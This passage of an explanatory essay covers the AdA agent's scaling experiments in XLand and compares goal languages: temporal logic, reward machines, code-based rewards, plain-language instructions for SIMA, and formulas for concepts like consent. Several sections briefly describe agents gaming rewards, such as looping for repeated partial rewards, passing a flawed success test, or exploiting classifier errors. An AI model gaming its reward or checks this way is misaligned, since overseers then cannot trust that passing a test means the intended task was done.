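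People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. In it, the player has to use a third object to push two others together, because touching or lifting those two destroys them. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training tasks. AdA did better than people on a task that required precise handling of eight objects on a high plateau.

The two Object Permanence tasks, which differ only in whether the goal names the black cube or the yellow one, also test whether AdA follows its goal. With few trials, AdA scored lower when the goal was the yellow cube, because it tended to go to the black one. AdA had received the correct goal but apparently followed a habit from training instead. After a demonstration of the right route in the first trial, it went to the yellow cube in the second.

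### What the scaling experiments varied

Four experiments varied the tasks, the network or the memory. Network sizes in the table are the number of parameters in the Transformer alone.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool: 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Memory, teacher, 25 billion timesteps of training | The larger pool gave higher scores, above all with the larger of two networks |
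| Terrain: one empty room or 4,000 worlds | 50,000 games, memory, 23 billion timesteps | Larger networks stopped helping sooner in the empty room |
| Network: 6 to 265 million parameters | Pool of 25 billion tasks, memory, teacher, 75 billion timesteps | Larger networks scored higher, above all with many trials |
| Memory: 600 to 4,200 timesteps | Pool of 200 million tasks, network, teacher, 25 billion timesteps | Longer memories scored higher, above all with many trials |

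*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* plots these effects as curves but does not state their size in the text. To measure chance variation, the team trained five agents that differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. According to the paper, the differences between methods were significantly larger, so the team trained only one agent for each setting.

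### More tasks

The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games (a game is a goal and its production rules), and the large one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The team trained networks with 23 million and 75 million Transformer parameters on each pool. Both networks did better with the large pool, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger network gained more. The team concludes that large networks are more likely to overfit a small pool by learning its particular tasks too closely.

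However, the agents saw too little of the small pool to have learned it task by task. Each accepted task ran for 30 episodes, or about 20,000 timesteps if the lengths and numbers of trials were spread evenly over their permitted ranges. An agent trained for 25 billion timesteps therefore practised roughly 1.3 million tasks, less than 1 per cent of the small pool.

Individual worlds and games did recur. At this rate, an agent would meet each world about 320 times in the small pool and 25 times in the large one, and each game about 25 times in the small pool and two or three times in the large one. The large pool probably helped because it had a greater variety of worlds and games. The experiment increased both together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

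The comparison may even understate the benefit. All four agents began by imitating the same teacher, which had trained on the small pool.

### More complex terrain

The AdA team tested the effect of complexity by training one group of agents in 4,000 worlds with varied terrain and another in a single empty room with 5,000 different arrangements of objects. Both groups had the same 50,000 games, so the number of tasks was similar (200 million and 250 million).

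In the empty room, performance improved as the Transformer grew to 42 million parameters and then fell, but in the varied worlds it was still improving at 75 million. The team infers that simple tasks can limit the benefit of a larger network.

The evidence for this is weaker than for pool size. The team tested only one network above 42 million parameters in the empty room, so the decline depends on a single agent. The two groups also had different teachers. The teacher for the empty room came from a line of more than six generations that began in the original XLand, and the team acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of complexity from those of distillation. The team also tested each group on its own kind of task. The results therefore show how performance in each group changed with network size, but not whether training in varied worlds makes an agent better at the same test.

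### Larger networks and longer memories

Larger networks did better after the same number of timesteps, but they also took more compute to run. When the team compared agents given equal compute, the best had about 57 million Transformer parameters. With that much compute, the largest network had trained for only 5 billion timesteps, against 23 billion for the 57-million-parameter network. It spent the first 4 billion of those partly imitating the teacher, so it had only 1 billion timesteps of learning without one.

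Much of the compute went to running the agent in the simulator, which the team suspects was inefficient on its hardware. Larger networks still did better when only the compute for updating the network was counted, though by a smaller margin.

A larger network also helped only when it started by imitating a small teacher. In a two-player experiment, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did better than one with 23 million when both started this way, but much worse when both trained from scratch.

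Longer memories helped even when a shorter one could hold the whole episode. Five trials take at most 1,500 timesteps, yet scores on five trials kept rising as the memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 timesteps. The team did not test whether long memories help more with a larger task pool, because all the agents in this experiment used the small one.

The length of training episodes mattered too. Agents trained on episodes of up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained on episodes of up to 24 trials, with a memory four times as long, kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes. Extending the memory without adding training trials did not help.

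### What this implies about goal languages

None of these experiments tested whether a richer goal language, which also makes the task space larger and more complex, would produce better agents. XLand 2.0 has only about 1,000 possible goals, so the small pool had around 50 games per goal and the large one around 500. The larger pool offered more ways to reach the same goals.

The 2021 experiments do not show whether training on more complex goal formulas made better agents. Stooke and colleagues trained their agents on goals with "and" and "or", but did not compare them with otherwise identical agents trained on simpler formulas. Comparing the 2021 agent with AdA would not isolate the effect of the goals either, because the network, training method, rules and tests also changed.

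An experiment to isolate the effect could use the original XLand:

1. Create two pools of 100,000 two-player games from the same 212 atoms. In the first pool, every goal is a single atom or its negation. There are 424 such goals, which allow about 180,000 ordered pairs. In the second pool, goals have up to three options of up to three atoms.
2. Choose the games so that a fixed reference agent succeeds equally often in both pools. Otherwise a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of logical richness.
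3. Train identical networks on each pool, with the same worlds, co-players and number of timesteps, and repeat the training with several random starting points.
4. Test all the agents on single-atom goals in new worlds, and on combinations of atoms that neither pool contained.

If the agents trained on richer goals did better only on combinations, they would have learned only to handle longer formulas. If they also did better on single atoms in new worlds, the richer language would have improved their general skills. A third pool with "and" but no "or" could separate their effects. The experimenters would also have to monitor the filter that selects training tasks, because in 2021 the selected goals came to have fewer options as agents improved, which would make the two pools more alike.

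### Results on XLand-MiniGrid

XLand-MiniGrid, the free grid version of XLand, made it possible to run such experiments with much less compute. Nikulin and colleagues trained a recurrent network on four benchmarks, each with a million tasks, and tested it over 25 trials. Performance was far from the best possible, especially at the 20th percentile. On the hardest benchmark, it was still far from the best possible after a trillion timesteps, ten times as many as in AdA's main run. More experience alone was not enough, although the method was much simpler than AdA's and had no Transformer.

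They also ran a test that bears more directly on goals. They removed some types of goal from training, kept all the rules, and tested the agents on the missing types, whereas AdA's held-out tasks mostly combined familiar goals with new rules. The agents in this test scored much lower on the missing types than on familiar goals in every benchmark, even the simplest. But they had to infer their goals from reward, so the result does not show how well an agent would interpret an unfamiliar goal that it could read.

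In another experiment, the agent did receive the goal and rules. After training on 65,536 tasks, it could solve simple new ones, but its 20th-percentile score was near zero. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) later trained a similar agent on about as many tasks in a simpler, one-room map, and report in *XLand-100B* that it generalised quite well to new tasks.

They then hid the goal and rules and trained copies of this agent further on individual tasks. On 36 tasks with more than seven rules, the copies did better than agents that started from scratch, which sometimes never earned any reward on the hardest tasks. Practice on many tasks helped agents learn difficult ones. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on each of 60 tasks separately, without such practice. Even with a Transformer memory, they failed on most of the hardest tasks,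 which required lining up two objects at an intermediate step.

The main purpose of XLand-100B was to record how agents learn. It contains the complete training histories of agents on 28,876 tasks, totaling about 100 billion timesteps, and took 50,000 hours of processor time to collect. Researchers can use it to train an in-context learner without running a simulator. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a Transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the recorded agents improve over time, a network that continues the pattern on a new task should improve too.

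The average return on 1,024 new tasks from a simpler companion dataset rose modestly, from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. The agents in that dataset had finished training with an average of 0.915. With the main dataset, the method worked on simple tasks but did worse as the number of rules increased, even on tasks from its training data. A second method, which predicts the best action from an unordered sample of experience, did not learn to adapt at all.

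Part of the problem was the training method. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) compared Algorithm Distillation, which learns to copy recorded actions, with three methods that learn to maximise reward. All four trained on the same 1 per cent of the simpler dataset. Algorithm Distillation reached an average return of 0.21 in the last episode, and the others reached 0.39 to 0.45.

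In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), agents first practise on goals they set themselves, then face 100,000 held-out combinations of goals, rules and objects. The researchers must choose which features of a state can count as a goal, and they note that this choice affects how hard it is to generalise to the benchmark's goals. So a goal language can shape what an agent learns even when nobody writes the individual goals.

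*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) re-examines an apparent advantage of agents with memory on a very small task, picking up a red ball in a 7 × 7 grid. It separates the effects of random starting weights, maps and chance in the tests. Acting at random succeeds on about 14 per cent of the test maps, so a low score is not evidence of learning.

### Do more varied tasks still help?

Recent experiments have begun to separate the kinds of variety that the AdA team changed together. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent combines objects in several steps to make a goal object. The agent receives a description of the goal object but not the steps. The researchers can vary the map, the objects or the structure of the steps while keeping the other two fixed.

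The agents first trained on one set of tasks, then moved to a new one. When the first set had little variety, their success rate dropped sharply after the move. More variety of any of the three kinds almost eliminated the drop. In a harder version with continuous movement, the drop shrank from about 0.95 after training with one assignment of objects to about 0.5 after training with 1,000.

Variety in the structure of the steps also improved the agents' performance on the first set after they had trained on the second, whereas variety in maps or objects had no visible effect of this kind. Of the three, structure is the closest to the logical form of a goal, but it concerns the order in which things have to happen, while XLand's formulas concern what has to be true at one moment.

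A study of robots suggests that the kind of variety in training should match the kind of generalisation one wants. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on one object in eight scenes with training on eight objects in one scene each. Training with more scenes was 6.6 percentage points better in unseen scenes, and training with more objects was 9.4 points better with unseen objects. If the same holds for goals, practice with varied formulas should prepare an agent for new formulas better than practice on more maps would, though eight tasks are a small basis for that conclusion.

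Variety can also hinder an agent whose weights continue to change. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row, varying maps and structures together. With 16 of each, the success rate at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from about 0.79 on the third set to 0.81 on the tenth. Larger networks, a Transformer memory and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove this plateau, and a physics-based game produced a similar pattern.

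One possible explanation is that the more varied sets contain more to learn, with 65,536 combinations of map and structure instead of 256. But the agents trained on them kept improving on the first set, from 0.77 to 0.93, without practising it again. Seth and colleagues conclude that these agents continued to learn what the sets had in common and learned less of what was specific to each new one. AdA avoids this problem in tests because its weights no longer change, but the problem would matter for an agent that had to keep training as people gave it new kinds of goals.

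## What have goals in temporal logic, program code and plain language added?

Suppose a designer wants a player in XLand to bring the black cube to the base, then return home, and never touch the red floor. If the base is a blue floor and home is a white one, the closest XLand goal is a single option:

- on(black cube, blue floor) and on(me, white floor) and not(on(me, red floor))

This formula mostly captures the order of events, because a player that carries the cube has to visit the base before it can stand at home with the cube delivered. The order fails only if the player can throw the cube that far or a co-player delivers it. The last atom adds almost nothing, since a player standing on the white floor is not on the red floor, whatever route it took.

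Three events are enough to write this aim in other languages:

- **delivered**: the cube is on the blue floor and the player is near it
- **home**: the player is on the white floor
- **red**: the player is on the red floor

XLand's atoms can already express each event at a single moment. Other goal languages can also specify how those events relate over time, and some change who or what decides whether an event has happened.

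### Combining learned skills

An XLand agent has to learn what each kind of formula requires. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) instead apply "and", "or" and "not" to skills an agent already has. The agent learns a few base tasks, and simple arithmetic then produces policies for combinations of them without more training.

In this algebra, a task is a set of final states that earn a high reward. For each base task, the agent learns the value Q(s, g, a), the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then heads for final state g. Suppose a room contains a blue circle and a purple square nearby, and a blue square further away. With made-up numbers, the values could be:

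| Task | Blue circle | Purple square | Blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect something blue | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Collect a square | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Blue and square (lower value) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue or square (higher value) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Not blue | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The separate column for each final state is what makes "and" work. An ordinary value function would record only the best number in each row, 0.9 for both base tasks. The lower of these is still 0.9, although the only blue square is worth 0.5. For "not", the rule is:

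**Q(not A) = Q(everything) + Q(nothing) − Q(A)**

Here "everything" is the task that rewards all final states, and "nothing" is the task that rewards none.

A few base tasks can cover many combinations. With eight final states, a designer can label each state with a different three-digit binary number and let each base task reward the states with a 1 in one position. Combinations of the three learned tasks then cover all 256 possible sets of final states.

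The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. All tasks must share the same deterministic world and final states. They can differ only in the rewards for final states, and each of those rewards must be one of two values. In a simple video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could also follow combinations such as "blue or square, but not both". The environment determined success by which object the agent collected.

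The algebra could combine "the cube is at the base" with "the player is at home", but it cannot ban the red floor in only one task. The player would cross the floor before the final state, and all tasks must have the same rewards before that state.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The main ones are:

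- **F a** ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later moment.
- **G a** ("always"): a is true now and at every later moment.
- **a U b** ("until"): b becomes true at some moment, and a is true at every moment before that.

There are two natural ways to write the delivery aim:

- With "always": G(not red) and F(delivered and F home)
- With "until": (not red) U (delivered and ((not red) U home))

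The two formulas differ in whether the red floor is still banned after the player gets home. With "always", the ban is permanent, so a finite episode can show that the player failed but not that it succeeded. With "until", the ban ends when the player gets home, and a program can report success at that point. The English word "never" could mean either.

To check a formula, a program can translate it into an automaton, a device with a finite number of states that moves between them when events occur. The "until" formula becomes:

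| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the cube | delivered | Return |
| Carry the cube | red | Failed |
| Return | home | Done |
| Return | red | Failed |

The automaton stays in its current state if none of these events occurs. This state serves as memory, which an XLand formula lacks. A Büchi automaton extends the idea to tasks that never end, such as going back and forth between two places. It accepts an endless run if the run visits certain states infinitely often.

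The automaton also needs a labelling function, a program that lists which atoms are true in each state of the world. In most of this research the designers supply this function, so it checks each atom the way XLand does.

In 2021, León and colleagues' agents followed instructions in a simpler temporal language, which would express the aim as two tasks in sequence: "not red until delivered", then "not red until home". The agents received +1 for reaching the goal of a task, −1 for each step that broke its condition and −0.05 for any other step. A violation did not end the task. León and colleagues state that they were not seeking strict safety guarantees, and they count a task as complete if its condition has held since the last violation.

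This turns the ban into a penalty. A step on the red floor adds 0.95 more penalty than an ordinary step, and that difference equals the penalty for 19 ordinary steps. Without discounting, a shortcut across one red tile gives a higher total reward when it saves more than 19 steps.

### Agents that follow unseen temporal formulas

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, end the episode at the first violation. Their agent trains on random sequences of steps, each of which names something to reach and something to avoid. It gets +1 for completing the sequence and −1 for breaking a condition. When it receives a new formula, it works as follows:

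1. A program builds the automaton and searches it for paths that satisfy the formula.
2. The agent's network estimates the value of each path from the current position.
3. The agent follows the path with the highest value until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

The 2021 XLand agent weighed its options in a similar way, but here each option is a sequence of steps. In one example, an agent must reach a green or a yellow zone while always avoiding blue. It should choose yellow if blue zones make the route to green risky. The estimates can reflect that risk because they include the conditions to avoid.

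DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of episodes on 16 complex formulas in three simulated worlds. It had not been trained on these formulas, although the worlds and atoms were familiar. An earlier method, which processes the formula's structure directly, succeeded in 7 to 100 per cent.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that agents struggle with long sequences of steps because they have practised only short ones. Their agent, GenZ-LTL, receives only the current step. It treats things to avoid as hard constraints rather than as negative reward, and if a step takes too long, it tries another path. On a harder set of formulas, it averaged 95 per cent success in a grid world, against 76 per cent for DeepLTL, and 98 per cent in a world of coloured zones, against 87 per cent.

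The difference in safety was larger on tasks without an end. In the world of coloured zones, DeepLTL broke a standing ban in 13 to 39 per cent of runs. GenZ-LTL did so in 3 to 7 per cent, so even the better agent doesn't guarantee that a ban will hold. These runs lasted ten times as long as the training episodes, which gave the agents many more chances to break the ban.

An agent that receives one step at a time can also finish that step in a way that ruins the next. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making all green zones disappear once the agent entered a purple one. Its agent, StructLTL, receives the whole sequence of steps and uses attention to take later ones into account.

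StructLTL also brings back XLand's goal format. It represents each step by two formulas in disjunctive normal form, one for what to achieve and one for what to avoid. A complete goal in XLand has the form of one such step. StructLTL's encoder works upwards from atoms to options to the whole formula, in nearly the same way as XLand's goal encoder.

The formulas are shorter than DeepLTL's lists of acceptable combinations. For instance, with atoms a, b, c and d, the four combinations in which a is true and c is false can be written as "a and not c". The shorter form matters most when many atoms can be true at once, as in a simulated warehouse where the agent carries crates and vases between regions.

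| Test | StructLTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks in which purple zones remove green ones | 92–94% | 78–89% | 49–65% |
| Take a crate to region B without putting it down on the way | 95% | 67% | 6% |
| Six tasks with an "and" of three atoms, after training on at most two | 77–97% | 4–78% | 45–77% |

GenZ-LTL normally simplifies the agent's observations to show only what to reach and what to avoid. This simplification doesn't work in the warehouse, so the last two rows use a version without it.

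The last row shows a kind of test that XLand lacked. The agent never saw an "and" of three atoms in training, so to succeed it had to extend what it had learned about shorter ones. Jackermeier and colleagues also trained StructLTL on sequences of at most two steps and tested it on sequences of up to 12. It did better than the other agents, although longer sequences were harder.

### Atoms with numbers in them

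The atoms in these experiments come from a fixed list. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses relations with blanks to fill, as XLand does, but its blanks can also take numbers. A robot arm might have to hold the red cube, bring its gripper to a given point, or turn it to a given angle. A small network for each relation converts the numbers into a form the agent can use, so nearby points have related representations.

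PlatoLTL also gives the agent guidance before an "and" becomes true. For the goal "hold the cube and have the gripper at point P", it would not work to score how close each atom is to being true and take the lowest score, the way XLand's formula takes the minimum of an option's atoms. An empty gripper would score best somewhere between the cube and P, where it satisfies neither atom.

Cloete and colleagues solve this by marking "hold" as a condition that usually lasts while the arm does something else. The guidance first leads the arm to the cube and then, once it has gripped the cube, to P. The extra reward depends on how the score changes from one state to the next, and the method gives every final state a score of zero, so the best policy stays the same.

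With this guidance, the arm succeeded in 75.7 to 97.1 per cent of episodes, depending on the formula, compared with close to zero on most formulas without it. The guidance made little difference in two simpler navigation worlds, where agents could find the goals by exploring.

The designer still has to supply the relations, the function that checks them and useful measures of closeness. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard for relations with complex meanings. A relation such as "tidy" would hide a lot of structure inside one atom. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), agents follow temporal formulas without a ready-made labelling function, so they must learn how their observations relate to the atoms.

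### What competence at ordered goals implies

Goals that specify an order also make it possible to prove something about the agents that achieve them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers goals that are lists of alternatives, like XLand's, but in which each alternative is a sequence of sub-goals. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repairs in order or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal can require a sub-goal to be met now, at the next step or eventually. The theorem's goal language can express "Deliver the cube, then go home", but it has no "until" or "always" for the ban on the red floor.

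The theorem states that an agent that is good enough at these goals must have learned a model of its world, and that the agent's choices are enough to recover it. The model gives the probability P of each possible next state after each action. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent observes the current one completely.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change.
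- The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions.
- The agent's choices involve no randomness.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals in a row, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose an action sometimes moves a robot up a slippery ramp. One alternative is that at most 30 of the next 100 attempts succeed, and the other is that more than 30 do. A competent agent chooses the likelier alternative, and its first action can reveal which one it chose. If the experimenter raises the threshold step by step, the point at which the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of P. The error of the estimate is at most:

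**√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]**

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for sequences of 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for sequences of 101. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on sequences of 1,001 sub-goals must still have a model accurate to within 0.07. But for a rare event with a P of 0.01, the limit for 101 sub-goals is about 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

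The formula gives no limit for n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could fix this. An agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its choices contain no information about the probabilities.

They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

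The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses a model to plan or that its network contains a separate part that predicts what will happen. The questions in the proof also differ from ordinary instructions. They test whether the agent can tell which of two events is more likely, using goals such as failing at least 70 times, which people would not normally give a robot.

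The result doesn't cover the 2021 XLand agents, which saw only part of their world and had goals that didn't specify an order. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent cannot fully observe. It also shows that competence at goals with only two sub-goals can be enough to recover a world model. A model recovered from an agent that acts partly at random is less accurate, because such an agent can mix two strategies without learning exactly which is better.

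### Reward machines

An automaton for a temporal formula determines whether the agent has succeeded. A reward machine is an automaton that also specifies a reward for each change of state, so it can pay the agent for partial progress. A machine for the delivery aim might be:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cube | delivered | Return | 0.1 |
| Return | cube leaves the base | Carry the cube | −0.1 |
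| Return | home | Done | 1 |
| Carry the cube or Return | red | Failed | 0 |

The row with the negative reward penalizes the agent when the machine returns to its first state. Without this penalty, the agent could push the cube on and off the base and collect 0.1 each time. After ten rounds, it would have earned as much as for finishing the task.

Experts usually write reward machines by hand. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them from a task description and an image of the environment. The model produces the states and rewards, Python functions that detect the events, and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can intervene. During training, the agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so similar instructions produce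 similar inputs.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues prove that the extra rewards leave the best policy for the original task unchanged if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and finishing gives more reward than the agent can get without finishing. All the machines in their experiments meet the first condition, for instance by subtracting 0.1 when the agent loses a key.

The proof does not guarantee that the machine describes the right task or helps the agent learn. In three of the seven groups of environments, a person had to correct the language model's work:

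- In one puzzle, the machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop its key.
- In another, it gave too few rewards along the way.
- In a set of robot tasks, agents learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person changed the sizes of the rewards.

In a game modelled on Minecraft, by contrast, the language model produced its machine without help. An agent that used this machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress.

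Creus Castanyer and colleagues also used XLand-MiniGrid in three tests. In the first, open language models of various sizes wrote machines for 1,000 tasks, and another language model scored them. Larger models were correct more often. Some models were better at writing the machine's structure than the code for detecting events. No person corrected the machines. The model that scored them belonged to the same family, Qwen, as one of the best models it scored, so the scores are weaker evidence than running the code would be.

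In the second test, a single agent trained on up to ten tasks at once. It kept a high success rate on all ten when it had both the machine's rewards and the instructions. With only one of the two, its performance fell as the number of tasks grew.

In the third, an agent trained on two tasks received a machine for a new task made of familiar steps and solved the task without further training. This is one demonstration with a handful of tasks, while XLand-MiniGrid's benchmarks contain millions. The language model also helped by breaking the new task into steps that agents in XLand-MiniGrid usually have to discover for themselves.

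### Program code as the goal

The event detectors in ARM-FM are already small programs. A designer can also write the whole goal as code. In outline, a success test for the delivery aim is:

```
at the start:
    delivered = false
    failed = false

at each timestep:
    if the player is on the red floor:
        failed = true
    if the cube is on the base and the player is near it:
        delivered = true
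    success = delivered and not failed and the player is home
```

The two variables store the history that the goal depends on. As written, the test stops counting the goal as met if the player steps on the red floor after going home, much like the LTL formula with "always". One more variable would make success permanent, as in the formula with "until".

Code can express nearly everything that XLand's formulas leave out. It can count, set deadlines, compare distances and loop over every object. In Stop Rolling, the XLand task of keeping a sphere off the red floor, it could measure the sphere's speed. But goals written in code are harder to compare. A program can check whether two XLand formulas are equivalent by trying every combination of truth values for their atoms, and algorithms also exist for comparing two LTL formulas. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs define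 the same goal.

Language models have made such code much easier to write. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, then revise them based on the results of training agents with them. The generated rewards led to better performance than expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. However, people had defined the measure of success for each task in advance, and the system used it to choose between rewards.

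*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives that decision to a language model too. The model proposes, in plain language, a task that should be new, interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. It then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the test of success. An agent trains on the task, and the outcome goes into an archive that guides later proposals. Unlike XLand's generator, which can only recombine its fixed relations and objects, OMNI-EPIC can invent a moving platform or a new kind of obstacle.

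The drawback of defining goals in code is that an error in the code changes the task. If the test for "cross the bridge" checks only how far forward the robot is, a robot that falls off and walks along the ground may pass. An XLand goal can also fail to match what its designer intended, but all XLand goals use the same tested relations, while each OMNI-EPIC task can have a new test with new mistakes.

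Eureka and OMNI-EPIC use code to define the reward during training, but their agents do not read a new program and act on it straight away. Neither system therefore shows how well an agent follows unseen goals written as code. An XLand formula served as both the reward and the agent's instruction, and the code in these systems replaces only the reward.

### Plain language

In plain language, the instruction is "bring the cube to the base, then return, and never touch the red floor". Anyone can write it, and nobody has to define a list of atoms first. But the sentence doesn't come with a program that checks whether the agent has followed it.

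SIMA, Google DeepMind's 2024 agent for commercial video games, receives the image on the screen and a short text, and it controls the keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly by imitating recordings of people playing, so its training did not need a reward for each instruction. Its tests did need a way to judge success, and DeepMind used three:

- In research environments built for the purpose, a program checked the state of the simulation, as in XLand.
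- In some commercial games, a program looked for text that the game displays after certain actions, such as a message about a collected resource.
- For other tasks, people who knew the game watched recordings and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

Most of the instructions were for simple actions that take about ten seconds, such as turning left, climbing a ladder or opening a map. In No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, SIMA succeeded in 34 per cent of tasks and human players in 60 per cent. The human score suggests that the judges were strict or that some instructions were unclear. It is also a more useful standard for SIMA than 100 per cent.

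To test SIMA on unseen games, DeepMind trained versions of it on all but one game. On average, these agents did nearly as well on the missing game as agents trained only on that game. Many skills, such as walking and using menus, carry over between games, so part of this success may reflect general competence at playing. DeepMind therefore also tested agents that received no instructions, and they did much worse. This shows that the agent's success depended on the goal it received, and XLand's experiments included no such check.

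SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is built on the company's large language model, Gemini. It can discuss a task with the user, explain its plan and follow instructions that include sketches or emojis. It succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA in the games used for training. It also did better in two settings it was not trained on, the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. DeepMind also tried it in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, where no programmer had written rules that could test for success.

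SIMA 2 can also practise without human recordings. Gemini proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and Gemini estimates from the recording how well the agent did. The agent then trains on the attempts and their scores. This method can assign a reward to almost any instruction in almost any game, but the reward now depends on Gemini's judgment. If Gemini tends to mistake a certain kind of failure for success, training can teach the agent to fail in that way.

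DeepMind says SIMA 2 still struggles with long, multi-step tasks and with checking whether a goal has been met. It also says the agent's memory of what it has done is fairly short. The delivery instruction is difficult for both reasons. A picture of the player at home with the cube at the base doesn't show the route the player took, so a judge has to examine the whole recording. Even then, a camera that points straight ahead may not show the floor under the player's feet. In XLand, the value of a single atom, on(me, red floor), shows at every timestep whether the player is on the red floor.

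## Could such a goal language be scaled up to state what people want?

A machine that reliably pursued written goals would be useful well beyond games. XLand suggests a hopeful argument for building one:

1. Designers can build complex aims from simple conditions, using "and", "or" and "not".
2. Training can produce a single agent that pursues any formula in a very large space, including formulas it has never met.
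3. People can read a formula, check it and change it.
4. People could therefore tell a capable agent what they want by writing it as a formula.

Stooke and colleagues built XLand to train capable agents and do not make this argument. Their results support the second premise within XLand, where the final agent earned some reward on all but a few per cent of the generated test tasks. Temporal logic and program code remove many of the limits on what a formula can express. The remaining difficulties concern the conditions themselves, what a formula leaves out, and the goal an agent actually learns.

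### Conditions for "consent" and "harm"

XLand's designers could define near(purple sphere, yellow cube) because the simulator stores the exact position and shape of both objects. Each of the 212 atoms is a short test on this kind of data, so it is either true or false at every timestep.

No such record shows whether a patient consents to an operation. A designer could use the atom signed(patient, form), but patients sometimes sign without understanding the risks, or under pressure from relatives. A better formula would break consent into parts: the patient understands the operation, is free to refuse, has agreed, and has not changed their mind. Logic can join these four atoms, but each one still needs a test, and "understands the operation" is about as hard to test as "consents". "Harm" is also difficult, because it comes in degrees and many useful acts, such as giving an injection, cause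 a little.

A trained classifier could supply the truth values, but it would make mistakes. If it judges each of the four atoms correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81 per cent of the time. Training an agent on these judgments can make the problem worse, because the agent learns to seek out states that the classifier wrongly accepts.

Research on robot planning has partly automated the invention of predicates. Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, began a block-stacking task with two hand-written predicates, for a block being on another block and on the table. Their program then searched for more:

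1. It generated candidate predicates from a simple grammar.
2. It used 50 to 200 demonstrations to estimate how long planning would take with each set of predicates.
3. It kept changing the set as long as the estimate improved.

The program invented four predicates, which roughly meant that the robot was holding a block, that it was not holding that block, that its hand was empty, and that nothing was on top of a block. In four robot planning environments, predicates invented this way helped a planner solve new tasks quickly, including ones with more objects and longer goals than the demonstrations.

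However, Silver and colleagues assume that people supply the predicates used in the goals, and that these are enough to describe every goal. The predicates that the program invents only help the robot reach a goal that somebody has already expressed.

Newer systems use large pretrained models to propose predicates. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests candidates, and a program keeps those that help a planner find plans similar to successful demonstrations while using less computation. A predicate for consent might be kept if the people in the demonstrations always asked before acting, but if they never needed to ask, it would only slow the planner down. *ExoPredicator* also simplifies perception, so it does not show how a robot would recognise a condition like consent through a camera.

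*SYMBOLIZER* (2026) deals with perception more directly, using a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to turn a picture or a description into a list of objects and the relations between them. For a relation such as on(cup, table), the model can supply the information that XLand gets from its simulator's records.

Pretrained models make the first premise more plausible by weakening the third. A designer could add harmed(person) to a system of this kind, and the model would probably evaluate it much better than any test written by hand in 2021. But the atom would then mean whatever the model classified as harm, and nobody could find out what that included by reading the formula.

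### Can people check a formula?

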